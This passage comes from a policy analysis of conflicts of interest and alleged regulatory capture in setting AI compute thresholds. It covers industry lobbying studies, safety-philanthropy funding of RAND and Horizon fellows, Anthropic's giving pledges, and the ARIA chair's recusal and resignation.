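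These counts measure what a small group of experts considered important, not how often each channel worked. The researchers recruited partly through people they knew, and the absence of lab employees may have made the results less favourable to industry. The interviews took place before California passed either of its bills and before the AI Act took effect, so the experts had few finished rules to judge.

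Later work has covered more material but has not solved the problem of proof. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that could enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. Companies and officials most often justified these actions by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

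The study calls capture an emergency but states that it did not try to measure how much of it occurs. An article about a company's lobbying can contain a "capture mechanism" even if the lobbying failed. The study's definition of the industry includes Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, and many of the instances concern copyright, privacy or labour law. It is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but it does not establish the third or fourth premise for any AI threshold.

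### Evidence in public comments

Companies could also gain influence by flooding officials with more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in a study from November 2026. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, choosing only those the government later responded to. These had attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns.

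The study used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments and checked the results against 101 hand-annotated documents. It then sorted the commenters into six types and compared how much each type cited, using a statistical model that adjusted for comment length and for some organisations commenting many times.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations. For comments of the same length, the other types compared with business as follows:

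| Commenter | Citations compared with business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. They were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations of several kinds, with 38 commenters accounting for 55% of it. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups.

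Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry dominate the information officials receive. That seems right, but counting citations misses a lab's most valuable evidence, which is unpublished. A company can also make its case in a private meeting without citing any sources. The researchers did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and they acknowledge that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress.

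They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" (experts who widen the range of options) because these groups cited many kinds of source. This is less convincing, since a group can cite 30 papers that all support its preferred threshold, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

### Counting officials and meetings

Campaign groups have tried to show the scale of industry influence by counting officials with conflicts of interest. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, a report from the consumer group Public Citizen, Everson and Pasternak (2026) reviewed 112 financial disclosures from senior Trump appointees at the Commerce Department. They said 30 officials, or 27%, had significant conflicts.

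Their definition is much broader than the law's. It includes former lobbyists, corporate lawyers and executives whose new jobs could benefit old clients or employers. Jeffrey Kessler, for example, represented more than 50 clients, including Meta, at a law firm before he took charge of the bureau that administers export controls. His case has some bearing on AI, but others have almost none. One involves a former life-insurance lobbyist who now oversees the agencies that produce economic statistics and the census. Although the department contains CAISI, the 30 are political appointees from across its 13 bureaus, so the figure doesn't estimate how many of the government's AI testers have conflicts.

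A financial tie can worry people and still fall outside section 208, as the report's account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shows. He sold his interest in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald to trusts that benefit his four adult children. Cantor holds about $1.2 billion of stock in the chip company Nvidia, according to Everson and Pasternak. Section 208 covers the interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children.

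Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) uses official records to count AI-related meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The total rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. The group also found that the people meeting these politicians promoted greater use of AI, or more infrastructure for it such as data centres, in 63% of the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022. Only 9% of the Scottish meetings included discussion of AI's risks.

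The true number of contacts is probably higher. UK ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu calls from lobbyists, and their special advisers do not have to declare any meetings with lobbyists. In Scotland, a video call counts only if the camera is on. The count also excludes meetings with technical staff, who would probably do most of the work on a threshold.

AI lobbying has grown similarly in the United States. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues had risen by 265% in three years. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit was fourth, but it makes tax and accounting software and is unlikely to have much interest in frontier AI.

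These numbers are good evidence that businesses have far more access than anyone else, but they do not show what officials did as a result. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because ministers had less reason to discuss AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Ten meetings about data centres may matter less to a threshold than one phone call about how to count computation. Counts of past jobs have the same weakness as counts of officials who leave for industry, because a former employee may favour her old company, resent it or have no view on the threshold. The counts mainly support the second premise, and investigators can use them to decide where to look for evidence of the third.

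### Influence without a payment

Companies can also affect advice by choosing what information to disclose, even if they give the adviser no money or other benefit. To judge whether 10^25 operations is a sensible threshold, an expert needs to know how much computation went into many models and what each could do. The companies have most of that information. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies withheld important facts and publicised favourable examples. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

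Suppose labs have trained 12 models with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and private tests found dangerous abilities in three of them. If the labs publish results only for the other nine, an adviser with no shares, grants or past job in the industry could reasonably recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. Replacing her would not help, because her successor would read the same nine results. The labs might have a legitimate reason for withholding the other three, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals.

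A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them best. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Disputes about how to count computation fit this description well.

The other influence is a shared outlook among experts on frontier models, who have often studied together, read the same papers and admired the same engineers. Companies can strengthen one side of a debate by funding or promoting academics who already agree with them. Academics who need a lab's computing power may also drift toward questions that interest the lab. But agreement among experts does not by itself show bias, because the evidence may be why they agree. Their agreement would be more suspicious if researchers outside the industry reached different conclusions from the same data.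 None of the interviewees suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars think financial regulators did with banks.

Ethics rules can do little about the influence of missing test results or of beliefs an adviser shares with most of her colleagues, because Section 208 and the one-year impartiality rule apply only to her ties. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement comes closer to addressing shared beliefs, but it applies only to formal committees.

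Wei and colleagues recommend not only stricter ethics and transparency requirements but also building technical expertise in government and civil society, finding independent funding for AI research and giving outside groups better access to policymakers. The most direct remedy for missing data is a legal power to obtain it, which the European Commission has and CAISI largely lacks.

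## The accusation of capture by safety philanthropy

Experts who want to work on AI thresholds without company funding mostly rely on a few wealthy donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics accuse these donors of capture too, arguing that they fund the think tanks, fellowships and researchers that governments consult, so officials hear the same view from several apparently separate experts and mistake it for neutral advice.

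Donors could skew the advice officials receive even if everyone were honest. For example, 100 experts might be split evenly between a threshold of 10^25 operations and one of 10^26. A donor who prefers the lower figure pays 20 of its supporters to work on policy full-time, and nobody pays the other side. An official who needs a briefing will then mostly meet supporters of 10^25, even though no expert has changed her mind and the donor has given no instructions.

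### The main funders

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of its giving goes to global health and animal welfare. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at more than $580 million.

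Other donors give less, or less regularly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for safety research for more than a decade. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

Three recipients of Open Philanthropy's money feature most in the accusation:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use |
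|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019–2021 | $97 million | Nearly all of the centre's funding |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | About $2.9 million | First class of policy fellows |
| RAND Corporation, a research institute | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
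| RAND | 2024 | $7.5 million in two gifts | Includes training and research |

The RAND amounts come from the *RAND Corporation* entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database, which also lists $6 million for a centre on technology and security policy. The five gifts add up to $29.5 million. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend all of it, and Open Philanthropy says it was impressed by his earlier work in government and at Georgetown. The gifts were a small part of RAND's budget, since it takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government. But government contracts usually pay for specified work, and money that a chief executive can spend as he likes may do more to shape a new programme.

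Tax filings suggest larger totals. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on these filings, counts $39.3 million to RAND from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, in 2023 and 2024. Granted AI, a similar site, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023, about 98% of the foundation grants it records for the institute.

The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in a 2024 blog post that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" on AI. The funder has also admitted to holding a concentrated share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* These admissions support the claim that one donor dominates the field, but they don't show that its grantees gave worse advice than officials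 would otherwise have received.

### Horizon's fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, largely through Horizon. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

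Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term dangers. They feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules restricting technology companies.

Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the institute's main role was "more cultural". Engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds, he said, and a nonprofit can help them find each other. Horizon has said that its donors do not choose the fellows or decide where they work. This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy planted particular people in particular offices, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about selection, because a fellowship that grew out of one donor's network may attract applicants who share that donor's outlook.

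If the fellows were trying to get a strict AI threshold, they had little success with Schumer's group. In their May 2024 roadmap, the four senators called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation and proposed no computation threshold. Fellows could still have influenced less visible work, such as which witnesses a committee called.

AI companies have also paid for congressional fellows. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Senate offices with money from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A senator who objects on principle to outside funding for fellows should object to it whether it comes from a philanthropy or a company.

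### RAND and the order of October 2023

RAND acknowledges that it helped with President Biden's AI order, but accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz set them out in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Matheny had said that RAND assisted with the drafting, and a spokesperson later said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties and the computation threshold.

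Cruz added that the order reflected all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This shows that RAND and the White House wanted similar things, but they might have agreed without RAND's influence. The reported drafts are stronger evidence of influence. Investigators could compare them with the final text to see what the White House accepted, changed or rejected.

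The $10.5 million gift also dates from October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. RAND must have done most of its work on the order earlier, and nothing in the database indicates that the gift paid for it. RAND's interest in further gifts is a fairer concern, since the same donor had already given it $5.5 million and might give more.

Cruz overstated some of the ties. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Facebook shares. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Cruz also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

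The most serious conflict in the case, however, is that Matheny was still an Anthropic trustee when RAND was helping with the order. Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to cross the new threshold. Its trustees hold no shares, but they owe duties to its trust and help choose the company's leadership. Section 208 did not apply to Matheny because he was no longer a federal official, and RAND's researchers were advising the government from outside. An agency could still have asked RAND to keep him away from that work and to disclose his role alongside any draft.

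RAND also runs several research centres under long-term federal contracts. Procurement rules require them to be objective, independent and free of organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. If one of these centres helped draft the order, its sponsor could have demanded details of the trusteeship and the gifts. Informal help from RAND staff outside the centres would not have triggered the same duty.

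Some members of Congress were already uneasy about the government's reliance on a small group of outside researchers. On 14 December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside AI safety research. They were concerned that NIST had not announced an open competition for the funding, and they criticised much of the field's research as self-referential and lacking outside review. Press reports linked the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND.

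The committee's complaint did not depend on anyone's motives. If an agency chooses RAND privately, nobody can tell whether it wanted the best researchers or simply the ones it knew. Publishing its criteria and letting several groups compete for the work would let outsiders see why it chose RAND.

### Who chose 10^26?

It is not publicly known who proposed the figure of 10^26 operations. It appears in section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so, given Politico's account, someone at RAND may have suggested it. Cruz's letter discusses the section but doesn't mention the figure.

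It is hard to tell from the threshold itself whether safety donors influenced it. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model at the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was five times higher and covered no publicly known model. A donor who wanted to restrict AI immediately would probably have preferred 10^25, the figure the European Union chose. But many safety researchers worry most about models that don't exist yet, so a threshold slightly above the frontier suits them. It also suited companies that wanted no new duties for the models they were already selling.

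California and New York later adopted the 10^26 figure through their own legislatures, where both industry and safety groups lobbied. Even a document proving that RAND had suggested the figure would therefore show only how it entered American policy. Critics would still need to show that the figure was bad for the public and that the White House would have chosen a different one without the funding ties.

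### Matheny and Buchanan

Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's CSET before he worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records from a freedom of information request to describe how Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET staff member, on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI by the time Biden signed the 2023 order.

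Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits during his government work, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Open Philanthropy had paid for the centre that employed him, but these records do not show that it paid him while he was a White House official.

The newspaper also pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, around the time the two men joined the administration. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep export controls in place. The connection between these events is rather indirect. The Biden administration had national security reasons to restrict chips, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls. The export controls also had no direct connection with the reporting threshold. The Washington Examiner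 acknowledged that the ties did not prove that donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Section 208 treated Georgetown's financial interests as Buchanan's own while he was on loan, but not the interests of Georgetown's donors. Matheny's part in the hiring raises a more ordinary issue, because Georgetown was his former employer and a party to the loan agreement. If he approved the agreement within a year of leaving the university, the impartiality rule could have required an ethics official to clear him. The newspaper did not report whether an official had done so.

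### How a grant compares with a shareholding

Philanthropists usually do not profit when an AI threshold changes, so their motives look purer than a company's. But their grantees can have more at stake than a small shareholder does.

Consider an adviser with $30,000 of stock in a company worth $3 trillion. A new threshold would cost the company $5 million. Her share of that cost is:

$30,000 × ($5 million ÷ $3 trillion) = $0.05

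Section 208 would normally disqualify an adviser whose holding is above the $25,000 limit for a general rule, even if she could lose only five cents. A donor who wants a particular threshold might fund a think-tank researcher's entire $150,000 salary, but section 208 would not normally treat that as a conflict if she joined the government on loan.

The law has a reason to treat the shareholder and the researcher differently. The threshold automatically affects the shareholder's finances, even if only by five cents, whereas the researcher loses money only if the donor ends the grant because of her advice. The donor might not notice the advice or might respect it, and the researcher might find another job. None of the reports on Horizon, RAND or Georgetown gives an example of a donor punishing someone for recommending a threshold the donor disliked. But people who want another grant may withhold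 advice they think a donor would dislike, and outsiders have no way to observe this.

As with industry ties, an investigator could look for researchers whose published views changed after they received a grant. Other evidence could include a donor commenting on drafts before an adviser sent them to the government, or an organisation losing funding soon after it supported a higher threshold. Counting grants cannot distinguish these cases from one in which a donor funded people who already agreed with it.

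Some critics object to the donors' ideology more than to their money, particularly the donors' links with effective altruism. Most conflict-of-interest systems do not treat beliefs alone as a conflict, and agencies would bias the advice they receive if they excluded only the officials who fear AI. Agencies can instead consult people who disagree with those officials. If a donor funds an official's salary, the agency can require disclosure and, for some tasks, recusal.

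The accusation is also harder to test because the critics disagree about what capture would produce. The critics in Politico feared that safety donors would distract Congress from regulating large companies. Cruz feared that they would bring in regulation that protected large companies from competitors. A high computation threshold with few duties might confirm the first fear, while a low one with expensive duties might confirm the second. If both outcomes count as proof of capture, the donors cannot disprove the accusation.

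### How US rules treat funding ties

The answer depends on who employs the adviser and when the money arrives, and hardly at all on what the donor wants.

| Funding tie | Section 208 | Other federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| A research grant that ended before government service | Normally creates no conflict | The one-year impartiality rule may apply if the adviser worked for the funder itself, but only when the funder is a party |
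| A current salary from a think tank that a safety donor supports | The think tank's financial interests count as the adviser's; the donor's do not | The personnel act allows the think tank to keep paying an adviser on loan |
| A fellowship that pays an adviser during service in a federal agency | The fellowship organisation's interests count if it employs her | Regular employees generally cannot accept outside pay for government work unless another law allows it |
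| A fellowship that pays an adviser during service in Congress | Does not apply | The ethics rules of the House or Senate apply |

Lazzaro attributed the fellowships in Congress and in federal agencies to the same personnel act, but that act does not cover senators' personal offices. The Senate instead requires anyone with an outside salary who works full-time for an office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct.

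A federal agency may also apply the impartiality rule's catch-all provision to a funding tie. For example, it could ask a fellow to stay out of a decision on a contract for her former funder, though the provision would rarely cover work on a general threshold.

Under these rules, the public learns little about who funds a scientist on loan. The scientist's salary appears to come from a university or a nonprofit, and a confidential disclosure form may not trace it back to the donor. The donor's own database does not fill this gap, because its RAND entries name broad programmes rather than the individuals whose salaries the gifts supported.

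### Donors who own shares in labs

The distinction between industry and philanthropy does not hold when a donor has invested in a frontier lab. Moskovitz and Tallinn backed Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led the funding round. Each could pay for advice that affected the value of his own shares.

In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer ended his personal interest in any future gain. But if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Under section 208, Moskovitz would also still have a conflict if he worked on a decision about Anthropic as a federal adviser while sitting on the charity's board.

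Tallinn has kept investing in labs while funding people who warn about them. He has told interviewers that owning shares gives him a voice inside the companies and displaces money from less cautious investors. He has also expressed unease about helping another lab compete. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have been awkward for Anthropic, so his public position did not simply follow his investment. He has also been an adviser as well as a donor, serving on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

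Investors with less interest in catastrophic risk have used similar arrangements. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies, but a rule that covered only safety donors would not apply to him.

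Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires its grant investigators to list financial interests and close relationships, including those with friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or require recusal, and staff cannot trade shares on a restricted list. The policy covers friendships more broadly than federal law does. It protects the choice of grants but does not regulate what grantees later tell a government.

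Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it lacked the personal stakes other players had in the rivalry between the labs. Most of its money so far has come from Facebook, but it has close personal ties to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for their future giving.

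### What the flotation changed

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their combined holdings at about $99 billion before the flotation. At the offer price the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Later share prices imply the following values, if the founders have neither sold nor given away any shares:

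| Date or price | Approximate value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|
| October 2026, last private price | $79 billion |
| Offer price, $83 | $112 billion |
| First day's close, $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 4 December, 45% above the offer price | $162 billion |

The founders have not said that all of the pledged money will go to AI safety, and much of it may pay for medicine or poverty relief. At the offer price, even 1% of the pledge would be $1.1 billion, nearly twice the $580 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the field. Anthropic's stock market filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable.

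The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation's valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a public benefit fund. Canelakes (2026) noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million of stock could direct as much as $4 million to a charity. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of this money has yet to arrive.

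These gifts could influence thresholds without any central plan. Anthropic's employees share information, friends and a financial interest in the company. If most of them liked moderate safety groups and disliked groups that wanted to halt AI development, the moderate groups would grow much faster. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone does not prove her charge, since a funder can have other reasons to reject a grant, but it casts some doubt on the common view that safety donors always support the strictest rule.

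The Next Web raised a related concern about timing. If independent testing depends on gifts of AI shares, a fall in the market would cut the testers' budgets just when labs might be tempted to save money on safety. That dependence would also give testers an interest in the prosperity of the industry as a whole, even if no donor tried to influence their work.

Some organisations have rules for this overlap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from frontier lab employees when Transformer asked in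 early 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore meet the formal requirement and still depend on donations from its large shareholders.

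The form of a gift also affects how US law treats it. If an Anthropic employee donates shares to a think tank that keeps them, the think tank has a financial interest in the company, and section 208 attributes that interest to any think tank employee on loan to the government. If the think tank sells the shares immediately, it has only cash, and the loaned employee normally has no conflict from the gift, though she may still hope that the donor gives again next year.

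## Disclosure and recusal in practice

A conflict-of-interest rule has little effect unless someone finds the conflict, chooses a remedy and checks that the adviser follows it. Britain is a useful example because its public spending watchdog has surveyed how government bodies handle conflicts, and in 2026 two parliamentary committees questioned ministers about a conflict at the research agency ARIA.

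### From declaration to publication

A working system has six steps:

1. The adviser declares her shares, jobs, funding and close relatives' interests, and updates the list when something changes.
2. An ethics official compares the list with the work she is going to do.
3. The official or a senior manager decides on a remedy, such as recusal or selling shares.
4. They put the terms in writing, including which companies and documents she must avoid and who will take over those tasks.
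5. Someone monitors whether she keeps to the terms.
6. The organisation publishes the interest and the remedy, so that outsiders can object.

The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) draws on a survey of 35 public bodies and closer reviews of six. Of the bodies surveyed, 91% required an annual declaration of interests from senior staff, but only 40% required one from all staff. None of the bodies the auditors spoke to could show that it routinely checked whether declarations were complete. A junior scientist who works out how much computation a model used might therefore never declare her shares in an AI lab unless she recognised the conflict herself.

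Bodies were much less likely to monitor remedies for conflicts than to agree them. Among departments and executive agencies, 96% agreed remedies when a conflict required them, but only 18% checked that staff complied. For public bodies further from ministers, the figures were 71% and 29%. In total, about seven of the 35 bodies checked compliance. At most of the others, an adviser could promise to stay out of a threshold review and then read its drafts without anyone noticing.

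Conflicts often arise when someone starts a new project, but the National Audit Office found that public bodies rarely expect project leaders to ask about them. Only nine of the 35 bodies made relevant declarations available to the employee's own team. The leader of a threshold review might therefore not know which colleagues own shares in an AI lab, even though human resources has their declarations. Procurement teams did better because procurement rules already require them to check for conflicts.

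Poor records also cause trouble for honest advisers. An adviser who declared her shares to a manager who has since left may be unable to prove she did. Government auditors have reviewed at least 20 public bodies since 2019 and found inadequate audit trails in ten of the systems they examined.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford helped set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute and later wrote the government's AI action plan. From July 2022 he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk scientific research. His case is evidence of how a department manages an AI expert's conflict of interest, but it does not involve a threshold decision, since ARIA sets no AI thresholds.

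Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to take a job at Anthropic, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament of 18 September (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict under the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019). The code requires board members to tell the department before they take another job, declare relevant interests publicly and withdraw from matters in which they have a financial interest. It leaves the department to decide whether someone can reasonably hold both jobs.

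In August the officials agreed mitigations with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic, and safeguards would stop anyone using information from his ARIA role to help the company. When the news came out, Anthropic added that procurement and programme spending would stay with ARIA's executives, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. The company also said an "ethical wall" would keep Clifford away from its commercial discussions with ARIA.

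The wall mattered because ARIA was already an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* cites a Sifted report that the agency holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers.

Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, became public on 2 September. He was to be its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that he said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure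 from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and tightened the terms.

| | Terms agreed in August | Terms until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | From decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic | Also from discussions and decisions about the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately, even indirectly |
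| Information | No use of ARIA information to help Anthropic | The same, and ARIA must not share sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately |
| Partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic | Clifford takes no part | No new ones at all |
| Public role | No term reported | Clifford must not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, and must raise any clash between the company's public positions and his duties |
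| Monitoring | The department keeps the terms under review | ARIA also reports to the department every fortnight |

The ban on new partnerships is the strictest of these terms, because it works even if Clifford's colleagues wanted to please him. Its drawback is that ARIA could not sign an agreement with Anthropic during those two months, however useful it might have been. The fortnightly reports are better than an open-ended promise to keep things under review, but ARIA's own staff write them and are reporting on their chair.

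Two committees asked how the department had reached its first decision. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which is Onwurah's letter, put four questions:

- What safeguards would maintain confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had the government made before it agreed that Clifford could hold both posts?
- What would stop people from sharing commercially valuable information, deliberately or otherwise?
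- Would the government ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal?

The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) contained six questions from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. He asked when Clifford had told the government, what the arrangement was, and which criteria the department had used to judge it. He also asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, whether it would publish the assessment and advice, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies.

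McDonald gave the date and described the mitigations. He also said he had asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's process. He did not release the assessment or say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal. Without the assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials misjudged the conflict itself or only how Parliament would react.

Britain's rules on jobs after government would not have settled the matter, because Clifford planned to hold both posts at once. The department had about a month to consider his plan privately, and the arrangement ended four days after it became public. If the department had published the terms in August, MPs could have objected before he took the job.

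### When recusal fails

ARIA's chair could recuse himself from Anthropic's business and still have plenty to do, because the agency also funds work on subjects such as neurotechnology and climate science. But Onwurah pointed out that much of the agency's research involves AI, so the broader recusal terms in September excluded the chair from more of his work than the August terms had.

An adviser whose whole task is to recommend one AI threshold cannot recuse herself from the part that concerns Anthropic and work on the rest, because her recommendation affects every frontier lab near the threshold. The agency can replace her, ask her to sell her shares, or give her a waiver, as the White House did for David Sacks.

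Recusal is also less reliable for people in charge. Suppose the director of a testing agency owns shares in a lab and hands the threshold decision to her deputy. The deputy knows about the shares and may want a promotion from her. Even if the director stays out of every meeting, she can affect the result through the project's budget or staffing. The National Audit Office found few established procedures for senior staff who are outside a project team but can influence its work.

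An adviser who recuses herself in good faith still remembers what she has learned. She may have read confidential test results from a rival of her new employer before she planned to change jobs. A recusal agreement can forbid her to use those results, but she may not be able to tell which of her later ideas came from them.

### A panel that loses five of its nine members

The problem grows when several advisers have conflicts at once. Suppose a panel of nine must choose between thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and five members have to withdraw because they work for affected labs or own shares in them.

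| Main expertise | Members at the start | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models | 3 | 0 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 2 | 1 |
| Economics of the AI industry | 1 | 0 |
| Law and enforcement | 2 | 2 |
| Biological security | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

If a quorum is a majority of all nine panel members, the four who remain after five recusals cannot hold a valid meeting. If the rules instead count only members who are free to take part, the quorum would be three, and at a meeting of three, two members (22% of the full panel) could decide the recommendation. If a recommendation needs the support of most of the full membership, as an alert from the EU's scientific panel does, even a unanimous vote of the remaining four would fall one short.

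The loss of expertise may matter more than the quorum. The remaining members can judge whether a threshold is enforceable and which biological risks it should address. None of them has trained a large model, so they may not notice if a developer's method of counting computation leaves out a compute-intensive stage of training.

Recusal can also leave a panel less balanced, even when each recusal is correct. Most rules require recusal for shareholdings but not for funding ties. Suppose five members of a nine-person panel recuse themselves because they own shares, and three of the remaining four draw their salaries from think tanks with the same safety donor. Those three were a third of the original panel and are now three-quarters of the members left.

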